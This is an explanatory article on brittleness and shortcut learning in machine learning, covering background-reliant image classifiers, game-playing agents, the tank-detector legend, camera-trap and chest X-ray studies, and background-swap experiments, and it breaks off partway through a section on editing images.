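# Brittleness under distribution shift: image classifiers that rely on backgrounds and game-playing agents that fail when a detail changes

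## What it means for a trained network to be brittle

In machine learning, a trained system is brittle if it does well on its usual test but tends to fail when something small about its input changes. An image classifier that recognises cows in meadows may miss a cow on a beach. A program that wins at a video game may start to lose when somebody changes a detail that a human player would hardly notice. Few researchers doubt that such failures happen. They disagree mostly about whether a given failure shows that the network never learned the task, or that it learned the task but failed because of something peculiar to the test.

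### Training and testing an image classifier

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train an image classifier, engineers collect photographs, label each with the right answer, and run them through the network in small batches. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. After each batch, an algorithm called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The engineers never specify what a cow looks like, so the network ends up with whatever rule lowered the loss on those photographs.

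Most of the trained network's layers turn the pixels into a list of internal numbers, called the representation. The last layer, the readout, turns that list into a label. A wrong label does not by itself show which part caused the error, because the representation could hold good information about the animal's shape while the readout gives the shape almost no weight.

Before training a network, engineers shuffle their photographs and set some aside. The network's accuracy on these unseen photographs is its test score. Engineers use it to detect overfitting, in which a network has merely memorised its training examples. But both sets come from the same collection, so any regularity in how people took the photographs is present in both.

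*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows the consequence in a toy example, a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures made the same way, but fell to random guessing when location no longer predicted shape, because it had learned to classify by location instead of shape. The original test could not reveal this, since shape and location always matched in those pictures. At least three rules would have passed it: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

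A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on later. A *core feature* is a property that defines the right answer, like the outline of the star. A *spurious feature* correlates with the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it, like the star's position. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature, and it works as long as the correlation holds. People decide which features count as core; Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". If the goal had been to sort pictures by layout, the star's position would have been a core feature, and the star-and-moon network would have learned the intended rule.

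### Cows and camels

The usual illustration is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. It might be given 500 photographs of each animal, with 475 of the cows on grass and 25 on sand, and 475 of the camels on sand and 25 on grass. A shape rule, which goes by the animal, gets 900 of the 1,000 photographs right and misses the rest because some animals face away from the camera or stand half behind a bush. A background rule, which answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, gets 950 right.

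Training lowers the error on these photographs, so it favours the background rule, which makes half as many errors as the shape rule. The test photographs come from the same collection, and the two rules rank the same way on them. The ordinary test is therefore misleading, because anyone who chose between two networks by test score would pick the one that ignores the animal. The background rule's weakness shows only when the backgrounds change.

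| Rule | Usual backgrounds (training and ordinary test) | Random backgrounds | Reversed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background rule | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Shape rule | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If the two rules make their mistakes independently and each outputs only "cow" or "camel", combining them is no more accurate on the training data than using the background alone. When they disagree, the odds are 19 to 9 that the background is right, so the best choice is to follow it every time. A real network works with graded evidence and could do somewhat better by weighing both cues, but it would still rely heavily on the background.

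The average test score hides this problem, but the test photographs can reveal it. Fifty of the 1,000 show an animal on the wrong background, and the background rule gets them all wrong. An engineer who sorted the test set by background and scored each group separately would find the shortcut without taking new pictures. This wouldn't work for the stars and moons, where the correlation had no exceptions, or when nobody has recorded the backgrounds. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, attribute part of the problem to the habit of shuffling data. The handwritten digits behind MNIST, a standard test collection, came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST mixed the writers evenly between the training and test sets, which discarded the information about which patterns hold from one writer to the next.

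The cow-and-camel problem comes from the same paper, as a thought experiment. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turned it into synthetic data in which the usual background appears 95%, 97% or 99% of the time, so the 95% above is in line with what researchers use. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) mistakenly describes it as a real experiment by Beery, van Horn and Perona (2018) in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. Their paper contains no cow-and-camel classifier, only a few cow photographs that they ran through a commercial recognition service as an illustration.

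Arjovsky and colleagues built a measurable version of the cow example. They coloured the MNIST digits red or green and trained a network to separate low digits from high ones. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that no rule based on the digit alone could beat 75% accuracy. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% once the link between colour and label was reversed. A network that saw the same digits in grey scored about 73% on both. The arithmetic of the cow example therefore does describe what training produces, at least when the data are set up to match.

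### When the rules tie

In the cow example, the wrong rule scores higher on the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish this situation from underspecification, in which many rules fit the data about equally well and the data do not determine which one training returns. If the data reward the wrong rule, two networks trained in the same way should fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues instead found networks that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training and matched each other on the ordinary test, but performed differently on tests with changed data. So a failure in one trained network may be an accident of one training run, and a study that tested a single network has not ruled this out. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the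 XOR Model* (2026) describes why training returns one rule rather than another that fits equally well as poorly understood, even for simple problems.

Formal definitions of a spurious feature differ between papers. According to *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a feature is spurious if it adds information about the answer beyond what the core feature provides during training, but adds none after deployment. The cow example fits this definition when the test backgrounds are random. If the shape rule answers "cow", a cow is 90% likely. A sandy background lowers that to about 32% in the training photographs, but has no effect when backgrounds are random. The definition does not cover the reversed test, where the background is still highly informative but in the opposite direction. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations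 and Compressibility* (2025) has a looser condition that covers both tests, which is that a core feature's relation to the label stays the same from training to test, while a spurious feature's relation changes.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three definitions of "shortcut feature" in the literature: one that fails under distribution shift, one whose link to the label is not causal, and one that tiny adversarial changes can overturn. They propose a measure that counts how often a network wrongly separates photographs of the same animal on different backgrounds and wrongly groups photographs of different animals on the same background. A network that relies only on the background scores 1, and one that always relies on the animal scores 0. This measure is useful because it describes what a particular network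 does, while the other definitions describe the data. A spurious feature in the data makes a shortcut possible, but a network may not take it. Geirhos and colleagues note, for instance, that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut with the stars and moons, because it applies the same filters across the whole image.

### Game-playing agents

Reinforcement learning replaces the labels with a reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the current screen of a video game, and chooses an action using its *policy*, a rule that maps observations to actions. The game then shows a new screen and sometimes gives a reward, such as a point in Pong. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a game. A neural network policy has a representation and a readout, as a classifier does, but its readout produces an action. Unlike a classifier's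 outputs, the agent's moves determine which screens it sees next, so one odd move after a small change to the game can lead it to positions it rarely or never met in training, where its next move is likely to be worse.

For a long time, game-playing agents were tested less strictly than image classifiers. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that research on Atari games scored agents on the same game they had trained on, with nothing held out. The stricter alternative is *zero-shot evaluation*, testing the trained agent on a changed task with no further training. To do this, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun, a platform game with a program that generates as many levels as the experimenter wants. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels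 did substantially worse on new levels than on their training levels, and some of the gap remained even with 16,000 training levels.

Testing an agent on new levels shows whether it has memorised the training levels, but can miss its reliance on a shortcut. Every CoinRun level starts the character at the far left and puts the coin at the far right, so a policy that heads for the coin and a policy that heads for the right-hand end earn much the same reward on every level the program can produce, seen or unseen. This is the same problem as in the star-and-moon example. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore advises experimenters to hold out whole scenarios, such as link failures when the task is to control a communications network, as well as random seeds.

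### Three kinds of small change

In this literature, a change is "small" if it barely affects the task. Swapping a meadow for a beach alters most of the pixels in a photograph, but the cow that the classifier has to identify stays the same. Researchers produce such changes in three ways, and the results support different conclusions.

A natural change of setting is one that already exists in the world. Beery and colleagues compared a network's performance on images from automatic wildlife cameras at sites it had trained on with its performance at new sites. Such results are directly relevant to how a system will perform in use, but they are weak evidence about what causes a change in performance, because vegetation, lighting, cameras and the mix of species all differ at a new site.

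An experimenter can change one meaningful element of an input and keep the rest, for example by replacing the background of a photograph, and then compare the network's answers on the two versions. D'Amour and colleagues call this a contrastive evaluation. If the answer changes, the edited element influenced it. The comparison doesn't show how often such pictures occur outside the laboratory.

The remaining kind of change is found by a search, in which an algorithm, or a second agent trained as an opponent, tries many alterations and keeps the ones that make the system fail. Geirhos and colleagues describe such adversarial attacks as tests on the worst-case data for one particular model. A successful search proves that a bad input exists, but it is poor evidence about the typical input because it discards every alteration that did no damage. Hand-made tests are also selected for difficulty,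 though less strongly. Geirhos and colleagues recommend tests on which most current models struggle, which is sensible for making progress but means that the published tests overstate how often an arbitrary change causes trouble.

### Three checks on a reported failure

A test for brittleness has to establish that the network was competent before the change. A network that guesses at random scores the same before and after, which is why Kirk and colleagues warn against reading a small drop as robustness. This happens in practice. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced a suite of games with generated levels, some games show a small gap between old and new levels only because the agents played both badly. Likewise, a low score on the changed task is no sign of brittleness if the original score was also low.

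Cutting a cow out of a meadow and pasting it onto a beach leaves seams and mismatched light, which might cause errors regardless of the new background. Pasting the cow onto a different meadow as a control helps separate the two effects. Suppose accuracy is 95% on the original images, 88% after a paste onto another meadow and 70% after a paste onto a beach. Then the change of background accounts for 18 of the 25 lost points and the editing for the other 7. Edited games need a similar control. If an agent fails after the ball is recoloured, training a new agent on the recoloured version will show whether that version is learnable at all.

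One test of brittleness is whether the changed task is still easy for people. Geirhos and colleagues require a good test to have a well-defined intended solution, which rules out testing a classifier trained on photographs on white noise, where there is no right answer. For games, the clearest case is a *simplification*, a change that makes the game no harder for people, because added difficulty then can't explain the failure. The comparison must also be fair to the machine. *Just aware enough* (2026) uses Firestone's 2020 distinction between competence, the knowledge a system has, and performance, its use of that knowledge on one occasion. A system can have the knowledge but perform poorly because of how the experimenter presented the task. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) re-examined a reported gap between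 human and machine object recognition and found that it disappeared when both were tested under more equal conditions.

Another case in the same paper does well on the first and third checks. Funke and colleagues trained a network to judge whether a line drawing contained a closed outline, and it reached 99.95% accuracy. When they changed the colour of the lines, its accuracy fell to about chance. People scored 88% on the original drawings and 91% when the lines were white instead of black.

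Finding out what the network had learned instead was harder. A second network, which could use only small patches of the image, scored close to 90% on the original task, apparently by spotting the loose ends of short lines. The first network probably relied on something other than this shortcut, because it still worked on drawings where the cue was unreliable, while the second network failed on them.

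## Case reports and tests of systems at new sites

Introductions to this subject tend to retell the same few failures: a tank detector that had learned the weather, a wolf detector that had learned snow, a recognition service that missed a cow on a beach, and a horse classifier that relied on a photographer's watermark. These examples vary widely in strength as evidence. The tank story has no known origin, the wolf detector was deliberately built to be flawed, and the cow example rests on three photographs. Studies that tested a working system at new sites and counted its errors provide much stronger evidence, although they seldom isolate a cause.

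### The tank detector

In the usual version of the story, the US Army trains a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network classifies every held-back photograph correctly, but does no better than chance on a new batch. In the original collection, including the held-back photographs, all the pictures of tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the pictures of empty woods on sunny days, so the network had learned to detect cloudy weather instead of tanks.

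Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, collected about twenty tellings of the tank story for the essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, and they disagree on almost every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood. The giveaway is cloud, the angle of the shadows, or (in the version that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told in 2011) two rolls of film that had been developed differently. The tanks are in sunshine in some versions and under cloud in others. None of the tellers cites a report of the experiment. The story can usually be traced back no further than the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who put it into print in 1992. Jeff Kaufman points out in *Detecting Tanks* that Dreyfus's paper calls it a "legend" and does not try to source it. Dreyfus repeated the story in a book the same year without calling it a legend.

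The tank story most likely began with a remark from the audience at a talk. In an email preserved in the LessWrong thread *machine learning and unintended consequences*, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote that he was the source. About half a century earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles, he had heard a speaker describe a network that could detect tanks in a picture of a field. Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, and suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright from dim. He doesn't mention anyone checking whether he was right.

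Researchers did work on detecting tanks. Kanal and Randall (1964), in *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis*, used a two-level classifier to find complex targets in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked so well on tanks that the Army agency behind the project made the final reports classified. Branwen suspects that Fredkin heard a talk about this project. If so, Fredkin's theory was probably wrong, because a 1962 report from the same group describes a filter that removes absolute brightness.

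That is a series of guesses, and because the final reports are classified, nobody can rule out that some tank network once failed this way. But several people searched for years without finding an original study, so the story has no value as evidence.

Something very similar did happen to Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whose account Branwen quotes. His students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, working through one box, and therefore one class, at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, in patterns that differed from day to day. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a saliency map, which shows which pixels influenced the answer, revealed that it was using the bubbles, not the insects. Dietterich's account is first-hand and specific, but it includes no error rates. It shows that this failure happens, but not how much accuracy such a classifier would lose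 elsewhere or how often researchers make the same mistake.

### The husky, the cow and the horse

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) intentionally trained the wolf detector to be a bad classifier for *Why Should I Trust You?*, a paper about a tool for explaining a classifier's answers. They picked twenty training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. The classifier was a simple readout on an early layer of a pretrained network. On sixty further photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

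The experiment tested people's judgments of the classifier. Twenty-seven graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, saw ten of its answers, eight of them right. Ten students said they trusted it to work in the real world. After they saw which parts of each picture had led to the answer, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow or background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This is decent evidence about how explanations affect people's judgments, though the sample was small. It does not show how often a network learns to rely on snow when nobody has arranged for it to, although Branwen found a 2017 article that retells the experiment as a case of this happening unplanned.

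The same paper reports a less famous case in which nobody introduced the flaw deliberately. A text classifier trained to separate online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity scored 94.0% on the ordinary test but only 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects, where guessing would give 50%. The cow-and-camel table shows the same pattern. The posts contained headers and author names that identified the discussion group. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed many of these words and retrained the classifier, its score on the ordinary test fell to 88.6% and its score on the web pages rose to 69.0%.

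The beach cow appears early in the camera-trap paper by Beery and colleagues. They gave three photographs of cows to a commercial service, ClarifAI, and reported its five most confident labels for each. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. A seaside photograph got "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", and another got "mammal" but not "cow". This fits the idea that the service relied on pasture backgrounds to recognize cows, but three pictures are weak evidence. ClarifAI was tagging whole scenes, so "beach" was a correct label for a beach, and "cow" might have been sixth on the list.

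The horse case is the best documented of the four. The organisers of PASCAL VOC, a long-running public competition in object recognition, had gathered its photographs automatically from Flickr, and the horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) traced a classifier's "horse" answers to this watermark. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when they cut the watermark out, and it answered "horse" when they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a car. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers nor the contestants noticed the watermarks for many years. The test photographs also came from Flickr, so they had little reason to notice.

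The classifier that relied on the tag was an older kind of system that summarised hand-designed image features without a deep network, though people often retell this as a story about neural networks. Branwen notes that Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a neural network on the same competition's photographs, and that it recognised horses by the right parts of the picture. It may have had its own shortcut, since it seemed to identify aeroplanes partly by the sky behind them.

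### Camera traps

None of these cases gives a rate of failure in use. Measuring that rate requires testing a classifier somewhere new and counting its errors. Beery and colleagues did this with camera traps, which biologists leave outdoors to take pictures when heat or movement triggers them. Camera traps suit this test well because each camera stays fixed, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer centres the animal or waits for good light.

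Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from twenty cameras, all in the American Southwest so that the plants and animals would be much the same from camera to camera. They trained on ten cameras and kept nine for the test at new sites. They used the remaining camera to choose the version of the network that performed best at an unfamiliar site, which if anything raises the new-site scores. At the ten training cameras, they trained on images from even-numbered days and tested on images from odd-numbered days. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled web photographs. They tested it on full images and on crops that showed only the area inside a box human annotators had drawn around the animal.

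| Input | Error at known cameras | Error at new cameras | Rise in points | Proportional rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 | 115% |
| Crop around the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 | 140% |
| Crop, counting a burst as right if any frame is | 5.52% | 12.06% | 6.5 | 118% |

Error roughly doubled at new cameras in every row. The network may have memorised the scenery, and the crops allow a partial check of this explanation. If the wider scene were the whole cause, a network that saw only the crops should do about equally well at old and new cameras. Its error more than doubled, a larger proportional rise than on full images, so something else must also contribute.

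Many factors could explain the errors. The cameras differ in make, and some use infrared while others fire a white flash. Animals pass at different distances and angles. In one of the failures that Beery and colleagues show, the network misclassified a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon. Even a tight crop includes some ground and foliage, so some background remains.

Cropping halved the loss, from 22 points to 11. The removal of background may not account for all of this difference, because cropping also makes the animal larger in the picture and removes the need to locate it. Separating these effects requires edited images, such as the background swaps that other researchers have made on ImageNet photographs.

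Beery and colleagues judge that the drop in performance at new sites is probably not due to those sites having more of the difficult species. The mix of species varies from camera to camera, but it was similar across the two test sets as a whole.

The known-camera scores may also overstate how well a classifier will work in later use. Beery and colleagues alternated training and test days because splitting the data at a single date made the test harder, as vegetation and animals changed with the seasons. Alternating gives a cleaner comparison between sites, but a biologist who trains a classifier this year and uses it next year also faces the seasonal change, which neither column reflects.

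Detecting animals transferred to new sites better than identifying their species. On a standard detection measure, a separate network that drew boxes around animals scored about 77% at known cameras and 71% at new ones. When the experimenters used its most confident box from each burst of up to five frames, it scored about 85% at both. A network could therefore find most of the animals at the new sites, and the difficulty was more in telling similar species apart, such as bobcats and cats.

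More training data helped, but inefficiently. Beery and colleagues fitted lines across species and estimated that a classifier needs about 500 training examples of a species to reach a certain level of error at known cameras and 10,000 to reach the same level at new ones. This twentyfold difference is rough because the lines explain, on average, only about a quarter of the variation.

Branwen thinks a tank-style failure is unlikely today because engineers usually start from a network trained on ImageNet and vary the colours and framing of their images during training. Branwen also doubts that biased datasets are a serious or common problem in practice. Beery and colleagues took both precautions, and the error still doubled. But their classifier got 59% of full images right at new cameras with fifteen kinds of animal to choose from, whereas the tank network fell to chance. Branwen cites a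 similar partial loss from *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011), where a car classifier's performance fell from 57% to 36% when it moved from ImageNet to PASCAL VOC. Users may find a partial loss harder to notice than a total one.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) turned this kind of comparison into a standard test in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets with natural distribution shifts. Its camera-trap task has 182 categories and again keeps the test cameras separate from the training cameras. Models trained in the ordinary way were 75.7% accurate on new images from known cameras and 71.6% accurate on images from new cameras. A score that gives every species equal weight fell much further, from 47.0 to 31.0. Most camera-trap images show a few common animals, so overall accuracy can fall only slightly even when a model does much worse on rare species, which are often the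 ones conservationists care about.

### The same place without the animal

Brookes, Kukushkin and colleagues (2025), in *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset*, devised a way to measure how much the background alone reveals about the behaviour of wild chimpanzees. They used 5,070 fifteen-second clips of chimpanzees, filmed at 389 camera locations in six African countries, and paired each with a clip from the same camera with no chimpanzee in it, usually from within an hour. Earlier studies made empty scenes by masking or painting out the actor, which leaves traces that a network might use. The paired clips avoid this problem because they are real footage of empty scenes.

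The researchers trained one set of networks on the chimpanzee clips and another on the empty clips, giving each empty clip the behaviour label of the chimpanzee clip paired with it. They then tested both sets on clips with chimpanzees, once at cameras from the training data and once at new cameras. The score is mean average precision, which is high when a network ranks clips that show a behaviour above those that do not. It averages over the 14 classes of behaviour, so rare behaviours count as much as common ones.

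| Network | Known cameras, trained on chimpanzee clips | Known cameras, trained on empty clips | New cameras, trained on chimpanzee clips | New cameras, trained on empty clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D ResNet-50 | 41.3 | 30.0 | 18.1 | 18.3 |
| 3D ResNet-50 | 49.3 | 31.7 | 30.9 | 21.4 |
| MViT-V2 | 51.5 | 32.7 | 35.3 | 24.0 |
| Guessing from class frequencies | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.9 | 14.9 |

Brookes and colleagues report that networks that had never seen a chimpanzee in training reached at least 65% of the ordinary networks' scores. That ratio slightly overstates the background's contribution, because guessing alone scores about 15 points. After subtracting the guessing score, background alone accounted for about half of the two stronger networks' performance at known cameras and between 41% and 45% at new ones. The 2D network scored nearly the same at new cameras whether or not it had seen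 chimpanzees in training, but this is the least informative result because both versions were barely better than guessing.

An empty clip can predict behaviour because chimpanzees climb where there are trees and feed where there is a termite mound. This complicates the distinction between core and spurious features, since a termite mound is part of the background but goes along with feeding on termites in any forest. A fallen log that happened to appear in three feeding clips predicts nothing at the next camera. The networks trained on empty clips presumably learned some cues of each kind, which would explain why they lost accuracy at new cameras but still beat guessing.

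The experiment shows that the background contains useful information, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary network relies on it. Brookes and colleagues combined the 3D network with its background-only counterpart, and the score at new cameras rose from 30.9 for the 3D network alone to 39.2. This suggests that the 3D network had not been making full use of the background, although combining any two networks tends to help somewhat.

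They also tried the opposite, subtracting the representation of the empty clip from that of the chimpanzee clip during training, at full strength at first and fading to nothing by the end. This also raised the same network's score, to 36.3. Adding background and removing it both improved performance at new sites, which is hard to reconcile with the simple view that background is a contaminant.

In real camera-trap clips, the chimpanzee may also walk off, leaving the camera filming an empty path under the same label. To imitate this, Brookes and colleagues lengthened the clips with empty footage and drew the training frames from the result. When they added as much empty footage as there was original footage, MViT-V2 lost only 0.4 points at known cameras but 6.4 at new ones, on a measure that pools all behaviours.

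The table also suggests that better networks have narrowed the gap between known and new sites, mostly for common behaviours. The gap remains large when rare behaviours count equally. On that measure, the 2D network, which handles frames separately, lost 56% of its score at new cameras. The 3D network, whose filters also span time, lost 37%, and MViT-V2, a transformer, lost 32%. On the pooled measure, where common behaviours dominate, MViT-V2 lost much less, going from 75.4 to 70.5.

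The 2025 results show that a network that does well at familiar cameras can still lose about a third of its score at unfamiliar ones. They don't settle how the models of 2026 would perform, since MViT-V2 dates from 2021. The scores also can't be compared directly with those of Beery and colleagues, who were identifying species in still images.

### When location is part of the answer

The background is even more useful for recognising an individual animal, as opposed to its species. Animals have home ranges, so knowing where a photograph was taken helps a great deal to identify the individual. In *Animal Identification with Independent Foreground and Background Modeling*, Picek, Neumann and Matas (2024) use separate models for appearance and location. One network scores each known individual by appearance, using only the animal's pixels. A second model scores each individual by location,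 using either the background or the camera's coordinates. The final score is the product of the two.

In the simplest version, the location score of individual *k* is proportional to exp(−α·*d*), where *d* is the distance between the camera and the place where *k* most often appeared in the training data, and α sets how quickly the score falls with distance. An animal far from its usual place gets a low location score, but a strong match in appearance can outweigh it. In Picek and colleagues' opening illustration, removing the background did not improve accuracy (49.3%, compared with 49.7% for the whole image), but adding location back as a score separate from appearance raised it to 60.9%. They report that accuracy doubled for animals that turned up in new places.

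*Impact of Background Removal on Cow Identification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026), a small study of dairy cows, shows how easily an identification test can reward a network for recognizing the background. Veterinarians photographed 166 cows on Bulgarian farms, taking several shots of each in sequence, so a cow's pictures often share a pen or a wall. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, identified 78% to 80% of cows from the full picture, 70% to 76% with the cow blanked out, and 54% to 60% with the background blanked out. Taken at face value, the network relied more on the background than on the cow.

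This is less certain because the experimenters filled the blanked area with white noise, which is itself an unusual input. A transformer, Swin-T, scored about the same on all three kinds of picture, so the cows' own markings did carry enough information. With 125 test pictures, each score has a margin of error of about seven or eight points either way. The study also did not move any cow to another farm, so it shows only that failure in a new stall, the case that matters to a farmer, is plausible.

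### Chest X-rays

Like a camera location, a hospital produces images with a recognisable look, and its patients have their own mix of diseases. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured the consequences in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*. They used X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

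A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. About a third of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against roughly 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health, so ranking patients only by source gives an AUC of 0.861. The network could have done this, because a separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the source of an X-ray was right more than 99.9% of the time. In two of their five comparisons, however, performance at an outside hospital was not significantly worse.

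Zech and colleagues then picked subsets of the training data in which the two sources had either equal rates of pneumonia or a tenfold difference. With the tenfold difference, the network did better on X-rays from the training hospitals but showed no similar improvement on those from Indiana. Since they had changed only the link between hospital and disease, this shows that the link caused part of the inflated score.

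Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers built datasets in which an X-ray's source nearly determined its label, because the positive X-rays came from one set of sources and the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, found that networks trained on such data looked accurate but did much worse at other hospitals. They also warn that testing at a new site can fail to reveal some shortcuts. If technicians at both hospitals mark or position their sickest patients in the same way, a network that relies on the marks or the positioning will do well at both.

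## Experiments that edit the image

The camera-trap and hospital studies could measure a drop in performance but rarely identify its cause, because so much differs between sites. Editing a photograph isolates the effect of one element, but a network may also fail because the editing damaged the picture, so these experiments need controls that rule this out.

### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) swapped the backgrounds of photographs, as in the cow-and-camel example. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) to make ImageNet-9, which has 5,045 training photographs and 450 test photographs per class. A segmentation algorithm cut the object out of each photograph. To make an empty background, they deleted the rectangle containing the object and filled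 the hole with copies of a strip from the rest of the picture. They pasted the cut-out objects onto these backgrounds and checked the test pictures by hand to remove bad cut-outs.

To control for damage from the editing, Xiao and colleagues also pasted each object onto the background of another photograph from its own class. The *background gap* is the accuracy on these same-class swaps minus the accuracy on random-class swaps, where the background can come from any of the nine classes.

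| Test pictures | ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes only |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Same-class swap | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Random-class swap | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| **Background gap** | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Background with no object | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The ImageNet-trained network's accuracy fell 19.9 points when the objects were moved to random backgrounds. It fell 13.9 points when the new backgrounds came from images of the same class, which leaves 6.0 points for the change in the background's class. Without this control, the background would have seemed more than three times as important. The 6.0-point gap is probably a low estimate, because a same-class swap can put a penguin in a forest, which would also mislead a network that associates penguins with ice.

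The gap was between 6 and 14 points for the five ImageNet-trained networks, and between 13 and 22 for networks trained only on photographs of the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the ImageNet-trained networks depend less on backgrounds, and the bottom row of the table supports this. But the two ResNet-50s were equally accurate on random backgrounds, and the nine-class network had a larger gap because matching backgrounds helped it more. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer classes or more training data could explain the difference. Finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points and more data barely changed it, so they leave the question open.

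They also trained networks on pictures with the object removed. The networks scored roughly 40% to 50% on ordinary photographs, where guessing would give 11%. The size of the deleted rectangle may explain a little of this accuracy, because a network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on background-only pictures.

Next, they searched for the most harmful background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network answer with the background's class instead of the object's. The worst insect background caused this error for 52% of the objects that were not insects. Randomly chosen backgrounds did much less harm, and the nine-class ResNet-50 was still right three times out of four.

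More accurate networks were generally better at classifying backgrounds alone, but they tended to have smaller background gaps. Of the networks trained on the nine classes, the weakest scored 41.5% on backgrounds alone and had a gap of 22.0 points, while the strongest scored 45.7% and had a gap of 13.0 points. Both trends can occur if better networks use the background more effectively but improve even more at using the object.

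Suppose a network adds up points for each class. Network A gives "dog" 2 points for a clearly visible dog and 1.5 for a lawn, while the better network B gives it 5 and 2. If the dog is pasted onto a coral reef that counts as strongly for "fish" as the lawn did for "dog", both networks still answer "dog". If the dog is also half hidden and earns half the points, A answers "fish", by 1.5 points to 1, while B still answers "dog", by 2.5 to 2. The real trend was uneven, however, since ResNet-50 had the smallest gap of the ImageNet-trained networks although two others were more accurate.

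To reduce reliance on backgrounds, Xiao and colleagues used the smaller ImageNet-9 training set to train classifiers on images whose backgrounds came from randomly chosen classes, so that the background did not predict the class.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | On same-class swaps | On random-class swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% |
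| Same-class swaps | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% |
| Random-class swaps | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% |

Training on random backgrounds removed a 20-point gap and raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 18 points, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by almost 13. Most of that drop seems to come from training on cut-and-paste pictures, because the network trained on same-class swaps lost 11 points even though its backgrounds were still informative. The loss of informative backgrounds may account for only about two points.

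### Adding, turning and shifting objects

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) tested object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and label it. They added an object to a scene and left the rest of the picture unchanged. In the title example, they pasted an elephant into a living room at various positions. The detector missed the elephant at some positions and labelled it a chair at one. Sometimes it stopped detecting a cup or a book elsewhere in the room.

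Many of their other printed examples come from a ranking by how many new labels appeared, so they are more dramatic than average. In a more informative count over 29 images, 20.6% of placements disturbed the detection of the original objects, using a fairly loose standard for matching boxes before and after the edit. The rate was only 4.5% when the pasted object covered none of the original objects, so most of the disturbance came from covering them.

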